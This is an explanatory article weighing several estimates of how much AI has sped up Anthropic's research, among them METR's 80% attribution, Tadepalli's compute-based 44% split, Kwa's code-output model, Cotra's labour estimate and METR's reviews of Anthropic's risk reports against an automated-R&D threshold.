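This 80% is a judgement that METR calls substantially uncertain, and METR's reasons for it are largely redacted. The researchers interviewed gave different explanations for the speed-up. One said that colleagues now test many ideas they would once have dropped because writing the code for each took a day or two. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Nor can AI's share be worked out from Anthropic's count of the research that Claude leads,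 because people might have done the same tasks almost as quickly.

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in research, it accounts for much less than 80% of the progress. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the 2, or 40% of current progress, and the pace without it would be 1.2. If the 80% is instead measured on a logarithmic scale, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else multiplies it by about 1.15.

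The forecasting group AI Futures Project seems to have used the logarithmic version. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. This estimate is uncertain because the overall acceleration is uncertain. With the same 80% share, an overall acceleration of 1.3 times would put AI's effect at about 1.2 times, and one of 3 times would put it at about 2.4.

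### Tadepalli's 44%

METR's statement about compute covers training, but companies also use compute to run the experiments that test research ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that this compute deserves much of the credit METR gave to AI.

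Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI multiplies labour by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, the pace is multiplied by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. The table shows the pace when K is 2.

| | Research compute unchanged | Research compute doubled |
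|---|---|---|
| Without AI's help | 1 | 1.37 |
| With AI's help | 1.46 | 2 |

On a logarithmic scale, AI's help accounts for 55% of the doubling and the extra compute for 45%. (AI's Shapley value, calculated in ordinary units, is also about 55%.) Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. This attributes 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the whole acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute, and the remaining 20% to whatever other factors METR had in mind.

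Both 80% and 44% can be right, because they rest on different assumptions about the extra compute. Suppose the company would never have doubled its research compute without AI, since its researchers could not have used it well. Then the pace without AI would have been 1, as in the top left cell, and the whole gain from 1 to 2 exists because of AI. If we instead hold compute fixed, we compare 2 with 1.37 and find a smaller effect. Tadepalli's 55% is a third quantity, which divides credit between two inputs that both had to increase for the pace to double.

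Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli's charitable reading of METR is roughly that it may have credited AI with the effects of compute that was worth buying only once AI had arrived. If so, Tadepalli and METR agree on the facts about this part of the acceleration but disagree about whether to credit AI for a purchase made because of it.

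Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. Someone forecasting how fast a company will move with better AI and freedom to buy more chips should include the purchases that AI prompts. A regulator considering a limit on research compute should ask what would happen with the AI but without the extra compute. In the table, such a limit would cut the pace from 2 to 1.46, removing a little over half the gain. Tadepalli therefore thinks the argument favours restrictions on research compute. Those restrictions would look much less useful to someone who took METR's 80% to mean that compute accounts for almost none of the gain.

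### How the split could change

The 55% assumes that research compute rose in step with AI's help. More generally, if AI multiplies labour by K and the company multiplies research compute by K^a, AI's share of their joint effect on a logarithmic scale is

0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45a).

AI's share is 55% when a is 1 and 100% when a is 0. Tadepalli gets a = 1 by assuming that each additional unit of compute costs the same as the last. Barlark reports that Tadepalli thinks this assumption is probably false. To get more research compute, a company has to buy more chips or divert them from training and serving customers, and both could become more expensive as research uses more chips.

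If the price of research compute rises as the company buys more, the company buys less and AI's share grows. For AI to get 80% of the joint effect, the price of an additional unit would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute. Even then, AI would get only 64% of the whole acceleration, because METR had already set aside 20% for other factors. AI would get METR's full 80% only if the company had bought no extra research compute in response to AI.

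Slow purchasing could have the same effect as high prices. If Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, AI would get credit for at least 80% of the joint effect. Tadepalli finds such a slow adjustment hard to believe, because allocating compute is such an important decision for the company.

AI's share also depends on the exponents. In this kind of model, a company that spends efficiently divides its budget among inputs in proportion to their exponents. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI's estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which suggests that the exponent on labour is below 0.55. If it were 0.4, AI's share of the whole acceleration would fall from 44% to 32%. But spending shares are a rough guide when a company is growing fast and has to sign contracts for compute years ahead.

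Tadepalli's argument mostly lacks evidence that Anthropic's research compute did grow faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including training and serving customers, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Compute that quadruples every year, both before and after October 2025, helps to explain the old pace but not why it doubled. The model can explain the doubling only if research compute rose above its earlier trend.

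The interviews are suggestive but ambiguous. One researcher said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, which requires compute. Another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". These comments suggest that extra compute is valuable, but also that Anthropic had not bought enough to keep up with its researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can buy more compute.

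Anthropic has also proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute. If the data showed research compute separately and went back to 2024, outsiders could estimate a instead of assuming it, which could settle much of this question.

A third possible cause is that progress became easier, so that the same labour and compute produced more of it than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this explains some of the speed-up and gives the example of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error. Davidson also takes the doubling as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments severely limits what extra labour can achieve. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right, because research compute would then have grown along with the labour.

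### What eight times as much code is worth

Another approach estimates the pace of progress from researchers' output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Unlike the share of code written by Claude, this figure measures a change in volume, so it bears on uplift. Kwa uses it to estimate how much more research each person produced.

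Eight times as much code isn't eight times as much research, because researchers also read, think, write and plan experiments. Kwa assumes that they spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI has not sped up the other half. In the simplest model, the value of their research is code^0.5 × other work^0.5, so the uplift is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

Kwa tested whether the figure would be much lower if coding and other work were strong complements, like left and right shoes, where more of one is little use without more of the other. The test varied the elasticity of substitution, which is low for complements and high for substitutes. Each row of the table assumes the same eightfold increase in code.

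| Elasticity | How much faster AI must have made coding | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift falls only slightly because people choose how to spend their time. If extra code were of little use, researchers would cut back on coding, and their code output could rise eightfold only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would leave them far more time for everything else. If coding and other work were perfect complements, code output could not double without AI speeding up the other work, so the eightfold rise rules that case out.

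The result is more sensitive to assumptions the table holds fixed. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI instead of 50%, the simplest model would give an uplift of 8^0.3, or about 1.9. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the uplift is between about 2.3 and 2.7. METR's first trial gave a central estimate that AI-written code uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same functionality. If that also applies here, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

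The method also assumes that researchers write more code only when it is worth their time. Some may write more because coding with an agent is fun. A reader who commented on Kwa's note described testing more product ideas than before, at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often. After weighing such problems, Kwa arrived at a central estimate of about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

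None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra research compute, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this to reconcile the estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress.

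### Twelve times faster at work

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure than Kwa's. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a figure of that size may be about right. A model's capabilities depend on both its training compute and its algorithms. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before for the overall pace of progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiment compute are equally important to finding better algorithms, and only labour has sped up, the increase in labour must be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers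 use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times, while accepting that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

But squaring is valid only if experiment compute has grown no faster than before. If Anthropic had tripled it relative to the old trend, improving algorithms three times as fast would take only three times the labour, instead of the nine times in Cotra's calculation. So the dispute about research compute also affects estimates of how productive Anthropic's researchers have become. The apparent match with the Slack polls is weak support because both ranges are so wide.

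The polls also don't define "12 times faster". Under the stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI provides a fourfold speed-up if the company would value it as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having an effect that large at the time. Many people who say AI makes them four times faster are probably thinking only of the tasks they give it.

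METR has also piloted an experiment that avoids self-reports, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for training a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

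Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, so it avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's second developer trial. Participants also couldn't choose tasks that suited the AI. But this design measures only how much more the newer model helps than the older one. The pilot also covers a single task with a clear measure of success, the kind of task for which the evidence of AI progress is already strongest.

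### Judging a threshold from surveys and private estimates

Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had to judge its own acceleration. Its February 2026 risk report drew partly on a survey of 16 employees about their use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including this survey, internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

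METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that such questions are hard to answer accurately. The sample size alone is a serious problem, because if one in ten employees had noticed something alarming, a random sample of 16 would include none of them almost a fifth of the time. METR also objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

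In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated one leading indicator in the private version as 1.97, and thought that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

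METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The estimates were too close to two and too uncertain for Anthropic to rule this out.
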